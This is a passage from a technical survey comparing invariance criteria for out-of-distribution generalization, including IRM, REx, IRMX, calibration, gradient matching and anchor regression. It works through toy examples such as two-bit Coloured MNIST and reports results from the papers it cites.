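| Y | X₂ | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

REx was nearly as accurate as IRM when the noise in X₂ varied, but when the noise in Y varied, its error on the X₂ weights was almost 200 times IRM's. Its weights on X₁ were still fairly accurate, although in the one-dimensional analysis REx drops X₁ completely. The results probably differ because requiring equal risk across three domains gives only two equations for the 20 weights (ten each for X₁ and X₂), so many different predictors can have equal risks.

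Scrambling the inputs did not change the pattern. When the noise in Y varied, the error on the causal weights was 7.76 for REx and 0.04 for IRM. Hidden variables that affect X₁, Y and X₂ did little harm when the noise in X₂ varied. With unscrambled inputs, REx had an error of 0.004 on both sets of weights, about the same as IRM, although the theorems do not cover this case.

Hofland's (2022) bachelor's thesis, *Understanding Risk Extrapolation (REx) and when it finds Invariant Relationships*, tested V-REx on linear models in which the scale of the inputs' noise varied but Y's noise term stayed the same. It simulated four kinds of shift: one in which X₂ was unrelated to Y, one with a hidden common cause, one in which X₂ was an effect of Y, and one that combined the last two. V-REx estimated the causal weights more accurately when samples were larger and training domains differed more. When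 both conditions held, it did about equally well under all four shifts. With enough data, it also outperformed ERM and IRM under the more complex shifts.

### Correcting for differences in label noise

The failed correction subtracts too much, because the variance of Y includes variation that comes from X₁, which a good predictor can explain. If the risks are equal after subtracting the variance of Y, the predictor explains the same amount of variance in every domain. The causal predictor explains more variance in domains where X₁ varies more, so REx rejects it. This is also why the correction did harm in tasks where the noise in Y was constant.

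The running example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The table gives the amount subtracted from the risk in each domain and the predictor that REx then selects:

| Baseline | Value at s = 10 | Value at s = 20 | Selected predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | X₂ |
| Variance of Y | 20 | 40 | 0 or 2X₁ |
| Lowest risk of any linear predictor | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.07X₁ + 0.93X₂ |
| Variance of the noise in Y | 10 | 20 | X₁ |

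If the baseline is the variance of Y, REx selects either a predictor that always outputs 0 or one that doubles X₁. Both have a risk equal to the variance of Y, so they explain none of it. REx selects the causal predictor only if the baseline is the variance of the noise in Y. That value is the causal predictor's risk, so the learner would have to know the causes of Y already or measure the noise separately, for example by having several people label the same examples. Krueger and colleagues think a suitable variant of REx might handle this kind of noise, but leave it to future work.

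The third baseline in the table turns risk into regret, the amount by which a predictor's risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk in that domain. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the highest regret instead of the highest risk, as group DRO does. They illustrate the difference with two domains. The value to predict is always 0.1 in the first, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The learner must choose between two constant predictions:

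| Prediction | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6 because its highest risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But 0.25 of the risk in the second domain is unavoidable noise, and 0.3 is much closer to the mean in the first domain and only slightly worse in the second. Minimising the highest regret therefore gives 0.3.

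Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which regret leads to a worse choice. One predictor has risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and another has risks of 0.51 and 0.4. A third has risks of 0 and 1, so the lowest achievable risk in the first domain is 0. The highest regrets of the first two are then 0.5 and 0.51, so minimising the highest regret selects the first. Group DRO selects the second, which is barely worse in one domain and much better in the other.

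Regret can take a lot of computation, because the learner also has to estimate the lowest achievable risk in each domain. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops faster algorithms for a fixed list of domains. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) assumes the learner also has unlabelled data from the test domain. It shows that minimising the highest regret in this setting is NP-hard under general convex constraints on the test distribution, and proposes a reward-based objective that also reduces the influence of unequal noise.

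Minimising this regret would not recover the mechanism in the running example, even if the regret were calculated exactly. The best linear predictor in each domain uses X₂, so the causal predictor, Y = X₁, has regrets of 9.1 and 19.0. Minimising the highest regret gives X₂ a weight of 0.93, almost the same as under ERM. Agarwal and Zhang describe IRM as a limit on each domain's regret, but their formula compares the predictor with the best one in the whole class, so a tight limit would exclude the causal predictor here.

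*Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020) instead compares predictors that use the same features. For each domain, the method trains one predictor on that domain and another on all the others, then tests both on that domain. The regret is the difference between their losses. If the only feature is X₁, both predictors are Y = X₁ and the regret is 0, however noisy Y is. In the running example, the total regret over the two domains is 0.03 for X₂ alone and 0.06 for both inputs together.

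The causal feature, X₁, is therefore the only one of these three choices with no regret, but its training risk is higher, so the regret penalty needs a large weight to favour it. If the objective is the sum of the training risks plus λ times the total regret, X₁ has the lowest objective of the three only when λ exceeds about 840.

The method no longer requires equal risks. Its condition is close to IRM's but can be stricter, because it tests a predictor on a domain left out of its training. For example, features that include each hospital's scanner mark satisfy IRM, but they can fail this test because the left-out hospital's mark doesn't appear in the training data. Jin and colleagues extended the method to molecules, where a domain is often a molecular core that occurs in only one training example. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the extension's average error in predicted properties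 was 41.7, compared with 52.3 for the best competing method.

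## Where IRM and REx disagree

When the noise in Y differs between domains, IRM can find the causal mechanism while REx selects an effect of Y. In other problems, REx finds the better predictor by requiring equal risk across domains. Its advantage sometimes comes from a gap between IRM and its trainable version, IRMv1, and sometimes from a weakness in IRM's definition.

### A two-bit problem that IRMv1 gets wrong

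In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, α and β are the probabilities that the digit and colour signals, respectively, differ from the label. Kamath and colleagues also study a version with α = 0.1 instead of the original 0.25, and with β = 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training domains. This looks easier than the original because the digit is the more reliable signal in both domains.

The result depends on whether IRM allows any classifier w (full IRM) or only linear ones (linear IRM, the version that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows). The table shows each method's output when the digit signal is +1 (the output changes sign when both signals do) and its risk, with half the squared error as the loss:

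| Method | Output if signals agree | Output if they differ | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.25 | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM at β = 0.9, but the outputs it lists give 0.30.)

Full IRM does not use colour, as intended, but linear IRM relies on it more than ERM does and has a higher risk at β = 0.9. Raising λ therefore increases IRMv1's test risk here, from 0.30 towards 0.38.

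All three predictors give outputs with the same sign as the digit signal, so each is correct 90% of the time in every domain. They differ only in confidence. When the digit signal is +1 and the colour signal is −1, the linear IRM output of 0.29 corresponds to a 65% probability that Y is +1, but the true probability at β = 0.9 is 99%.

### Why the linear constraint admits extra solutions

Linear IRM checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would lower the risk. Full IRM checks each output value separately. The next table compares the linear IRM predictor with the true mean of Y when the digit signal is +1:

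| Colour signal | Prediction | Mean of Y at β = 0.2 | Mean of Y at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

In both domains, the prediction is too high when the signals agree and too low when they differ. Multiplying the predictions by a number slightly above 1 would reduce one error and increase the other, and the two effects on the risk cancel exactly. They contribute +0.0069 and −0.0069 to the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty at β = 0.2, and +0.0182 and −0.0182 at β = 0.25. The predictor does not satisfy the full IRM constraint, because the mean of Y at a given output differs between the domains.

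Léon Bottou, one of the researchers who introduced IRM, worked out when such solutions exist. Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, where X₁ is the digit signal and X₂ the colour signal, and let A = 1 − 2α. The derivative is zero in a domain if

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂A(1 − 2β) = w₁A + w₂(1 − 2β)

Subtracting this equation for one value of β from the same equation for another leaves 2w₁w₂A = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the digit-only predictor and the one that always outputs 0. The other is w₁ = 1/(2A), and substituting this back gives

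w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4A²))

These extra solutions exist only if A² is above 1/2, meaning α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original task has α = 0.25, so linear and full IRM agree there. At α = 0.1, the extra solutions have w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331. With the logistic loss, the same failure occurs only when the digit signal is even more reliable, with α below 0.077.

More training domains do not remove the extra solutions. For any fixed predictor, the derivative is a linear function of β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Further domains can only change which solution has the lowest total risk. Linear IRM selects the predictor in the table when the average β is below about 0.29, and the digit-only predictor when it is between 0.29 and 0.71. Above that, it selects the other extra solution, which gives colour a negative weight. In the linear model studied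 in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by contrast, IRM uses only invariant features once there are more domains than spurious feature dimensions.

The failure is milder in neural networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Coloured MNIST with α = 0.1, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test risk. For each method, the network with the lowest training objective did about as well on the test domain as always predicting 0. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour in separate branches, a setup closer to the two-bit problem.

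### Equal risk on the same problem

Let a be the output when both signals are +1, and b the output when the digit signal is +1 and the colour signal is −1. As before, the output changes sign when both signals do. Increasing β by a small amount then changes the risk at the rate

½(a − b)(2 − (1 − 2α)(a + b))

The risks in the two training domains are equal only if this is zero, so either a = b or a + b = 2/(1 − 2α), which is 2.5 at α = 0.1. If a = b, the predictor ignores colour, and its lowest risk is 0.18, at a = b = 0.8. If a + b = 2.5, the lowest risk is 0.281, at a = b = 1.25. Exact REx therefore selects the digit-only predictor with outputs of 0.8 and −0.8, as full IRM does.

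A shorter argument covers every predictor and every α. The risk is linear in β, so a predictor with equal risks at two values of β has that same risk at β = 0.5. Colour carries no information about the label at β = 0.5, so such a predictor cannot have a lower risk than the best digit-only one. Requiring equal risk also rules out the linear IRM solution, whose risk rises by 0.017 between the training domains, compared with 0.011 for ERM.

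The trainable forms of REx need stronger settings here than in the original task because the training domains are more alike. MM-REx must extrapolate from β = 0.25 to β = 0.5 in steps of 0.05, so it ignores colour completely only when L is −5 or lower, compared with −3 in the original task. For V-REx, the digit-only predictor has a lower objective value than the ERM predictor only when λ exceeds about 1,600, compared with about 120 in the original task. At λ = 10,000, V-REx still uses colour slightly, but its risk at β = 0.9 is about 0.19, close to the ideal 0.18.

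### Two invariant predictors with different risks

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the inputs X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the label is −1 or +1. X₁ takes each value with probability 1/3 in every domain. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and is otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. θ varies between domains and can take any value between −1/6 and 1/3.

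In every domain, the mean of Y is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The mean given both inputs changes with θ in a way that prevents any predictor that uses both from being invariant. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by computer, checking all 511 groups of input combinations that a representation could merge. This leaves two useful invariant predictors:

- 0.3X₁, with a risk of 0.47 in every domain
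- 0.3X₂, with a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ

The second risk changes because X₂ gives no information about the label when it is 0, which happens more often as θ rises. If every training domain has a negative θ, 0.3X₂ has the lower risk in all of them, so IRM selects it. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0, and the risk of 0.3X₂ approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting 0.

More training domains would not help here either, because for almost any two domains, the predictors invariant across those two are also invariant across all values of θ. IRM's definition requires the mean of Y at each feature value to be the same in every domain, but it allows the frequency of each value to vary. Requiring the whole joint distribution of features and labels to match across domains would exclude 0.3X₂, but no predictor could meet that requirement if some labels were more common in one domain than in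 another.

Requiring equal risk excludes 0.3X₂ and allows 0.3X₁. Using 0.3X₁ instead of 0.3X₂ adds little risk if the test domain resembles the training domains. At θ = −0.1, 0.3X₂ has a risk of 0.461, only 0.009 lower than that of 0.3X₁. But requiring equal risk also allows 0.3X₁ + 0.6X₂, which, like 0.3X₁, has a risk of 0.47 in every domain. Its weight on X₂ is twice the best value, so the loss from overstating X₂ cancels the gain from using it. IRM excludes this predictor because scaling it down would lower its risk.

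### Training domains with different mixes of inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compares IRM and REx on three versions of Coloured MNIST in which the training domains also differ in their mix of inputs. The amount of imbalance depends on a number p, which the researchers varied from 0 to 0.5. The mixes differ more as p gets smaller, and at p = 0 the two training domains have no inputs in common. The versions define p differently:

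- **Class imbalance:** p is the share of images showing digits from 0 to 4. This also changes how common each label is.
- **Digit imbalance:** the researchers removed the digits 0 and 5, and p is the share of images showing 1, 2, 6 or 7. Two of these digits belong to each class, so the balance of classes stays the same.
- **Colour imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, and p is the share of the first version within each colour.

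In all three, the link between colour and label still differs between the training domains, as in the original task.

V-REx was significantly more accurate than IRM in every version when both used the original IRM settings, with three runs at each level of imbalance. To check whether poor settings explained IRM's results, the researchers drew 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p. The combinations varied the network's size, its learning rate, the length of training, and the strength and timing of the penalty. At small values of p, no IRM run had a test accuracy above 50%, the level of random guessing. The success rates for REx were:

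| Version | p | REx runs above chance | IRM runs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0 |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0 |

These rates show that REx can work where IRM does not, but also that most settings fail. At high values of p, IRM succeeded more often than REx. That comparison counted a run as a success only if it was also more accurate in training than on the test domain. This excluded networks that had learned the opposite of the colour rule, and REx produced such networks more often than IRM did.

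The two-bit version of the original task suggests why IRM performs poorly. Suppose p = 0 in the colour-imbalance version, so that the shade of red or green identifies the domain. A network can then apply each domain's best rule, and both rules use colour. This satisfies IRM's definition, because no input occurs in both domains, and the IRMv1 penalty is 0. The network's risks in the two domains are 0.161 and 0.264, while the digit-only predictor's risk is 0.375 in each, so IRM selects the network that uses colour.

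Requiring equal risk excludes this solution, but a network that recognises the domain can still equalise the risks by predicting worse in the easier domain. Both risks are then 0.264, which is still lower than 0.375. Even exact REx can therefore fail when the domains share no inputs.

### IRMX: both conditions together

Since each condition excludes some bad predictors that the other allows, one can impose both. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, call this combination IRMX. With fixed penalty weights, its objective is

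Σₑ Rₑ + λ₁ · Σₑ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² + λ₂ · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

The middle term is the IRMv1 penalty and the last is the V-REx penalty. Chen and colleagues also propose a form of Pareto optimisation that adjusts the weights during training.

The exact version of IRMX provably repairs linear IRM in the two-bit problem. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, and for either squared or logistic loss, only the digit-only predictor and the one that always outputs 0 satisfy both conditions. These are the same two predictors that full IRM allows. The proof assumes that the output changes sign when both signals do. Without this assumption, other predictors can satisfy both conditions under squared loss, but the digit-only predictor still has the lowest risk.

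Equal risk alone solves the two-bit problem, so Chen and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the IRMv1 penalty. They trained networks on Coloured MNIST with β = 0.1 in one domain and moved the other domain's β closer to it. V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's. They attribute this to the V-REx gradient vanishing as the risks become more alike. This explanation seems incomplete, because both penalties shrink with the square of the difference in β for the ERM predictor in the two-bit problem. The three-valued example gives a clearer reason to use both conditions, since the IRM condition excludes 0.3X₁ + 0.6X₂ and equal risk excludes 0.3X₂.

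With fixed weights, IRMX did not outperform V-REx on Coloured MNIST. Chen and colleagues report these test accuracies in per cent over ten runs:

| Method | Original task (α = 0.25) | Kamath and colleagues' version (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMX | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 90 |

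In the two-bit analysis of the α = 0.1 task, ERM and linear IRM both reach 90% accuracy. The networks were much less accurate, so the analysis does not explain all of their errors. But V-REx and IRMX did better than IRMv1 on this task, as the theory would suggest. *RMBRec* (2026) compared REx with two IRM penalties in a recommender system that learns from several kinds of user behaviour, and REx again gave the best overall results.

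Adding the equal-risk condition can also rule out the correct predictor. Chen and colleagues prove that, with squared error, every predictor allowed by full IRM has the same risk in every domain if the average of Y² and the distribution of the features are the same in all domains. The original linear example, in which the noise in Y differs between domains, does not meet this requirement. In that example, the only linear predictor with equal risks is Y = X₂, which linear IRM rejects, so the result of training depends on the relative size of the two penalties.

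*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) combines IRM and REx by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training domains. This method cannot remove the extra solutions in the two-bit problem, because the penalty for those solutions is zero at every β.

The table compares the criteria when their conditions hold exactly and data are unlimited:

| Criterion | What it requires in every domain | If the noise in Y differs between domains | If feature values become more or less common | Two-bit problem with α = 0.1 |
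|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | The same mean of Y at each feature value | Can still find the mechanism | Still allows the feature, even if its risk changes | Ignores colour |
| Linear IRM | No gain from rescaling the predictions | Can still find the mechanism | Still allows the feature, even if its risk changes | Uses colour |
| Equal risk (REx) | The same average loss | Can reject the mechanism | Rejects the feature if its risk changes | Ignores colour |
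| Linear IRM and equal risk (IRMX) | Both of the above conditions | May have no solution | Rejects the feature if its risk changes | Ignores colour |

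## Other kinds of invariance and how they relate

IRM holds the mean of Y at each feature value constant across domains, and REx holds the average loss constant. Other methods hold other quantities constant, and different methods can favour different features on the same data. Below, Φ is the representation and Pₑ is the distribution in domain e.

### The distribution of the features

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) looks for features that are distributed alike in every domain:

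P₁(Φ(X)) = P₂(Φ(X))

The network has two classifiers on top of its features. One predicts the label and the other predicts which domain the example came from. The objective is

label loss − λ · domain loss

Training adjusts the features and the label classifier to lower this objective, and adjusts the domain classifier to raise it. The features therefore change until the domain classifier can do little better than guess. The method was designed for domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from the test domain, but it can also align several labelled training domains.

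Its justification is a bound on the test error with three main parts: the training error, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest total error that one classifier can reach in both domains. Training reduces the first two parts but can increase the third. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with one input:

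- In the training domain, X is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½.
- In the test domain, X is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½.

A classifier that predicts 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, makes no errors in either domain. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the test inputs aligns the two distributions perfectly, since both become uniform between 0 and 1. But the label is then 1 in the upper half of the training domain and the lower half of the test domain, so the two error rates of any classifier that uses the shifted inputs add up to 100%.

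Alignment also fails when label frequencies change. If the features have the same distribution in two domains, any classifier that uses them predicts each label at the same rate in both. So if 50% of labels are 1 in one domain and 90% in the other, the classifier's error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for two classes, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that exact alignment is too strict when the domains only partly overlap, and gives examples where ERM on the labelled domain does better.

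Balanced labels are not enough to make the method safe. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, each colour appears in half of the examples in every domain, so the colour signal alone satisfies the condition. The digit signal alone also satisfies it, but using both signals does not, because how often they agree changes between domains. Exact matching therefore selects colour, which has a lower training risk than the digit signal (0.255 compared with 0.375).

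### The distribution of the features within each class

A stricter-looking alternative compares only examples with the same label:

P₁(Φ(X) | Y) = P₂(Φ(X) | Y)

The adversarial version uses a separate domain classifier for each class. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* describes a version that also aligns the features after correcting for class frequencies. In the two-bit task, this condition keeps the digit signal and rules out colour, because the share of examples with the wrong colour changes between domains.

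The condition allows label frequencies to change. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds between two domains, a classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to at most twice its highest error rate on any class in the training domain. A classifier that is wrong on at most 5% of each class in training therefore has a test error of at most 10%. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) points out that if the label frequencies also stay the same, so does the joint distribution of features and labels.

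The condition can reject the right features if the stable features themselves vary within a class. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, construct an example in which the label is 1 when a stable quantity c is at least 0. The learner observes X₁ = c + d and X₂ = d, where d is an offset that depends on the domain. All the ranges below are uniform:

| Domain | d | c when Y = 0 | c when Y = 1 | X₁ when Y = 0 | X₁ when Y = 1 |
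|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

X₁ has the same distribution within each class in both training domains. The rule X₁ ≥ 1.5 makes no training errors, but its accuracy in the test domain is 62.5% overall and 25% on the positive class. The feature X₁ − X₂ equals c and gives perfect accuracy in all three domains, but it violates the condition.

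Mahajan and colleagues instead require two inputs to have the same representation when they come from the same underlying object, such as photographs of one person from different angles. On a synthetic task with an unreliable linear feature and a stable nonlinear one, this method reached 78% test accuracy, compared with 58% for ERM and 56% to 65% for three class-conditional methods. The experiment paired examples by the value of the stable feature, which a learner would not normally know. Data augmentation supplies pairs from the same object, such as an image and its rotated copy.

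### Calibration in every domain

A model is calibrated if its probabilities are correct on average. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require this in each domain separately. With labels 0 and 1, the condition is

Eₑ[Y | f(X) = p] = p for every output p and every domain e

Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 90% probability of illness, but 85% of those in one hospital are ill and 95% of those in another. The model probably relies on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals.

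Calibration in every domain implies that the mean of Y at each output is the same everywhere. Conversely, if that mean is the same everywhere, one can relabel the outputs to make the model calibrated without raising its squared error. The condition is therefore full IRM with the model's output as the only feature. Its trainable penalty adds up, over the domains, the average of

(cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) · k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

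over all pairs of examples. Here pᵢ is the model's confidence in its predicted class, cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, and k is largest when the two confidences are close. IRMv1 lets an error at one output cancel an error at another, which is why it uses colour in the two-bit problem with α = 0.1. Wald and colleagues show that their penalty leaves only the digit-only predictor and the constant one there.

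Some errors can still cancel, because outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 both mean 90% confidence. If the true frequencies for these outputs are 85% and 5%, the predictions are correct 85% and 95% of the time, which averages to 90% when the two outputs are equally common.

Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on Gaussian features gives spurious features zero weight if it is calibrated in enough domains and those domains vary sufficiently. They also trained 300 networks on Coloured MNIST using ERM, IRM and their own method. Test accuracy had a correlation of −0.92 with calibration error in the training domains and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty, so calibration error may be a better guide for choosing between trained models.

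Calibration shares a weakness with full IRM, since it also accepts the predictor 0.3X₂ in Kamath and colleagues' example with three-valued inputs. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the calibration approach to multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups, and develops an algorithm for regression.

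### Gradients and their variances

Gradient matching asks that every domain pull the model's weights θ in the same direction:

∇R₁(θ) = ∇R₂(θ)

In practice, one common version rewards a large inner product between the gradients instead of requiring them to be equal. The assumption is that an update that helps in one domain but not in another is fitting something specific to the first. This can fail when label noise differs between domains. In the original linear example, the gradient differs between the two domains at Y = X₁ but not at Y = X₂. Exact gradient matching therefore selects X₂, the effect of Y, as REx does.

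Fishr compares the variance of per-example gradients across domains. If vₑ is this variance in domain e, computed for each weight of the final classifier, the penalty is the average squared distance between vₑ and its mean over the domains. The variance also depends on the inputs. Suppose Y = X₁ + N, where N has variance 1 in every domain, and the model predicts Y = X₁. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for one example is −N · X₁, and its variance equals the variance of X₁. If the variance of X₁ is 10 in one domain and 20 in another, which is ordinary covariate shift, Fishr penalises the causal predictor, but both IRM and REx would accept it.

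### A quantile of the risk

Eastwood and colleagues' percentile method limits how often the risk is high without requiring it to be equal. For a chosen probability q, it minimises the smallest r for which

P(Rₑ(f) ≤ r) ≥ q

where e is a random domain from the population that supplies both the training and the test domains.

The choice of q determines which domains the learner may ignore. Suppose the colour in the two-bit task is wrong 10% of the time in 95% of domains, and 90% of the time in the rest. At q = 0.9, the best predictor is the one fitted to the common domains, with a risk of 0.16 there and 1.18 in the rare ones. At q = 0.97, the learner can no longer ignore the rare domains, and the best predictor uses only the digit, with a risk of 0.375 everywhere. If the training sample contains no rare domains, the learner cannot recover their frequency from the data, whatever the value of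 q.

### Reversing the IRM condition

IRM compares the mean label at each output. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, compare the mean output at each label, so their condition is that

Eₑ[f(X) | Y] is the same in every domain

The trainable version, MRI-v1, requires only that Eₑ[f(X) · Y] be the same. For a linear model this is a linear equation in the weights, so the problem stays convex for the usual losses. In the two-bit task, the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ gives

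Eₑ[f(X) · Y] = w₁(1 − 2α) + w₂(1 − 2β)

If two domains differ in β, their values are equal only if w₂ = 0. This therefore removes the extra solutions that make IRMv1 go wrong at α = 0.1.

Huh and Baidya tested both methods on Coloured MNIST and on a variant with a more reliable digit signal. They trained each method with a fixed penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts an extra multiplier during training. The table shows test accuracy in per cent and test risk under cross-entropy, for which uninformative predictions have a risk of 0.69:

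| Method | Training | Original accuracy | Original risk | Variant accuracy | Variant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 10 | 1.44 | 80 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1 | Fixed penalty | 23 | 0.69 | 52 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1 | Augmented Lagrangian | 66 | 0.69 | 91 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1 | Fixed penalty | 63 | 0.66 | 86 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1 | Augmented Lagrangian | 65 | 0.64 | 90 | 0.29 |
| ERM, colour made uninformative | – | 74 | 0.58 | 94 | 0.24 |

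With a fixed penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to an output of 0. Others have reached about 67% with IRMv1 on the original task, so part of this gap comes from the training settings. With the augmented Lagrangian, the two methods had similar accuracy, but MRI-v1 had a clearly lower risk on the variant. Accuracy cannot detect a predictor that uses colour only to adjust its confidence. (The paper describes the variant's digit signal as correct 90% of the time, but the 94% in the last row implies less noise than that.)

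The method needs the distributions of the label and of the stable features to be the same in every domain. The original linear example violates this because the variance of Y differs between domains. In that example, the full condition excludes no linear predictor, so the method selects the ERM solution. MRI-v1 excludes every useful linear predictor, which leaves one that always outputs 0.

### Anchor regression

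Anchor regression is a linear method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. When the domain label is the anchor, it minimises the average over domains of

Varₑ(Y − f(X)) + γ · (Eₑ[Y − f(X)])²

At γ = 1 this is the mean squared error, as in ERM. As γ grows, the method forces the mean error in every domain towards 0.

Suppose a hidden factor H with variance 1 affects both variables, with X = d + H and Y = X + H, and the training domains have d = −1 and d = 1. For the predictor bX, the objective is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)². This is exactly the risk in a domain where d² = γ, so the solution has the lowest worst-case risk over all shifts up to √γ in size:

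| γ | b | Risk at d = ±1 | Risk at d = ±2 | Risk at d = ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The causal slope of 1 is best only for large shifts. The guarantee assumes a linear system in which the domains shift the means of the variables. If the domains change only the variances, the mean errors are already 0, so anchor regression gives the ERM solution at every γ.

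### Features that are invariant but redundant

Any of these conditions can allow more than one predictor. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) addresses one such case for IRM, in which the stable features already determine the label.

Suppose the shape signal always equals Y (+1 or −1), while the colour signal is wrong in 10% or 20% of cases, depending on the training domain. The feature "shape + ½ colour" takes the values ±½ and ±1½, and its sign always equals Y. Like shape alone, it satisfies IRM's condition and allows perfect training accuracy. But if the colour signal is three times as strong in a new domain, the feature has the wrong sign whenever the colour is wrong.

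The information-bottleneck addition breaks the tie by selecting the representation with the lowest entropy, a measure of how many bits it takes to record a feature's value. Here, shape alone takes 1 bit and the mixed feature takes 1.6. Entropy is hard to compute for a neural network, so the practical method adds a penalty on the features' variance to the IRMv1 objective.

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, penalise the entropy that remains once the label is known. They prove that the right penalty removes features that are invariant only in the training domains, under three main assumptions:

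- The stable and spurious features are independent given the label.
- The learned feature is a linear mixture of the two, and all three have variance 1 within each class.
- The stable feature has less entropy within each class than the spurious one.

The last assumption can easily fail. If the digit signal is wrong 25% of the time and the colour signal 15% of the time in every training domain, their entropies given the label are 0.81 and 0.61 bits. IRM could not reject colour in that case, and the entropy penalty would favour it.

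### The causal structure decides which invariance is right

The original linear example shows how far these conditions disagree. The table gives the linear predictor with the lowest training error that satisfies each condition exactly:

| Quantity held constant | Selected predictor |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the output | Always 0 |
| Distribution of the output within each value of Y | 0.97X₂ |
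| Mean of Y at each output | X₁ |
| Average loss | X₂ |
| Gradient of the risk | X₂ |
| Mean output at each value of Y | 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂ |
| Mean of output times label | Always 0 |
| Mean error | 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂ |

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that the right condition depends on how the data arise. They assume that spurious factors, such as the lighting in a clinic, affect X but not Y. These factors are related to Y only through a hidden common cause, whose distribution changes between domains. All the causal mechanisms stay fixed. They prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description, and that features unaffected by the spurious factors satisfy a different condition in each:

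| Structure | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina | Features given the label |
| The features include causes and effects of the label | Predicting disease from a range of medical tests | Label given the stable features |
| The hidden cause also affects the label directly | Predicting whether readers find a review helpful | Distribution of the stable features |

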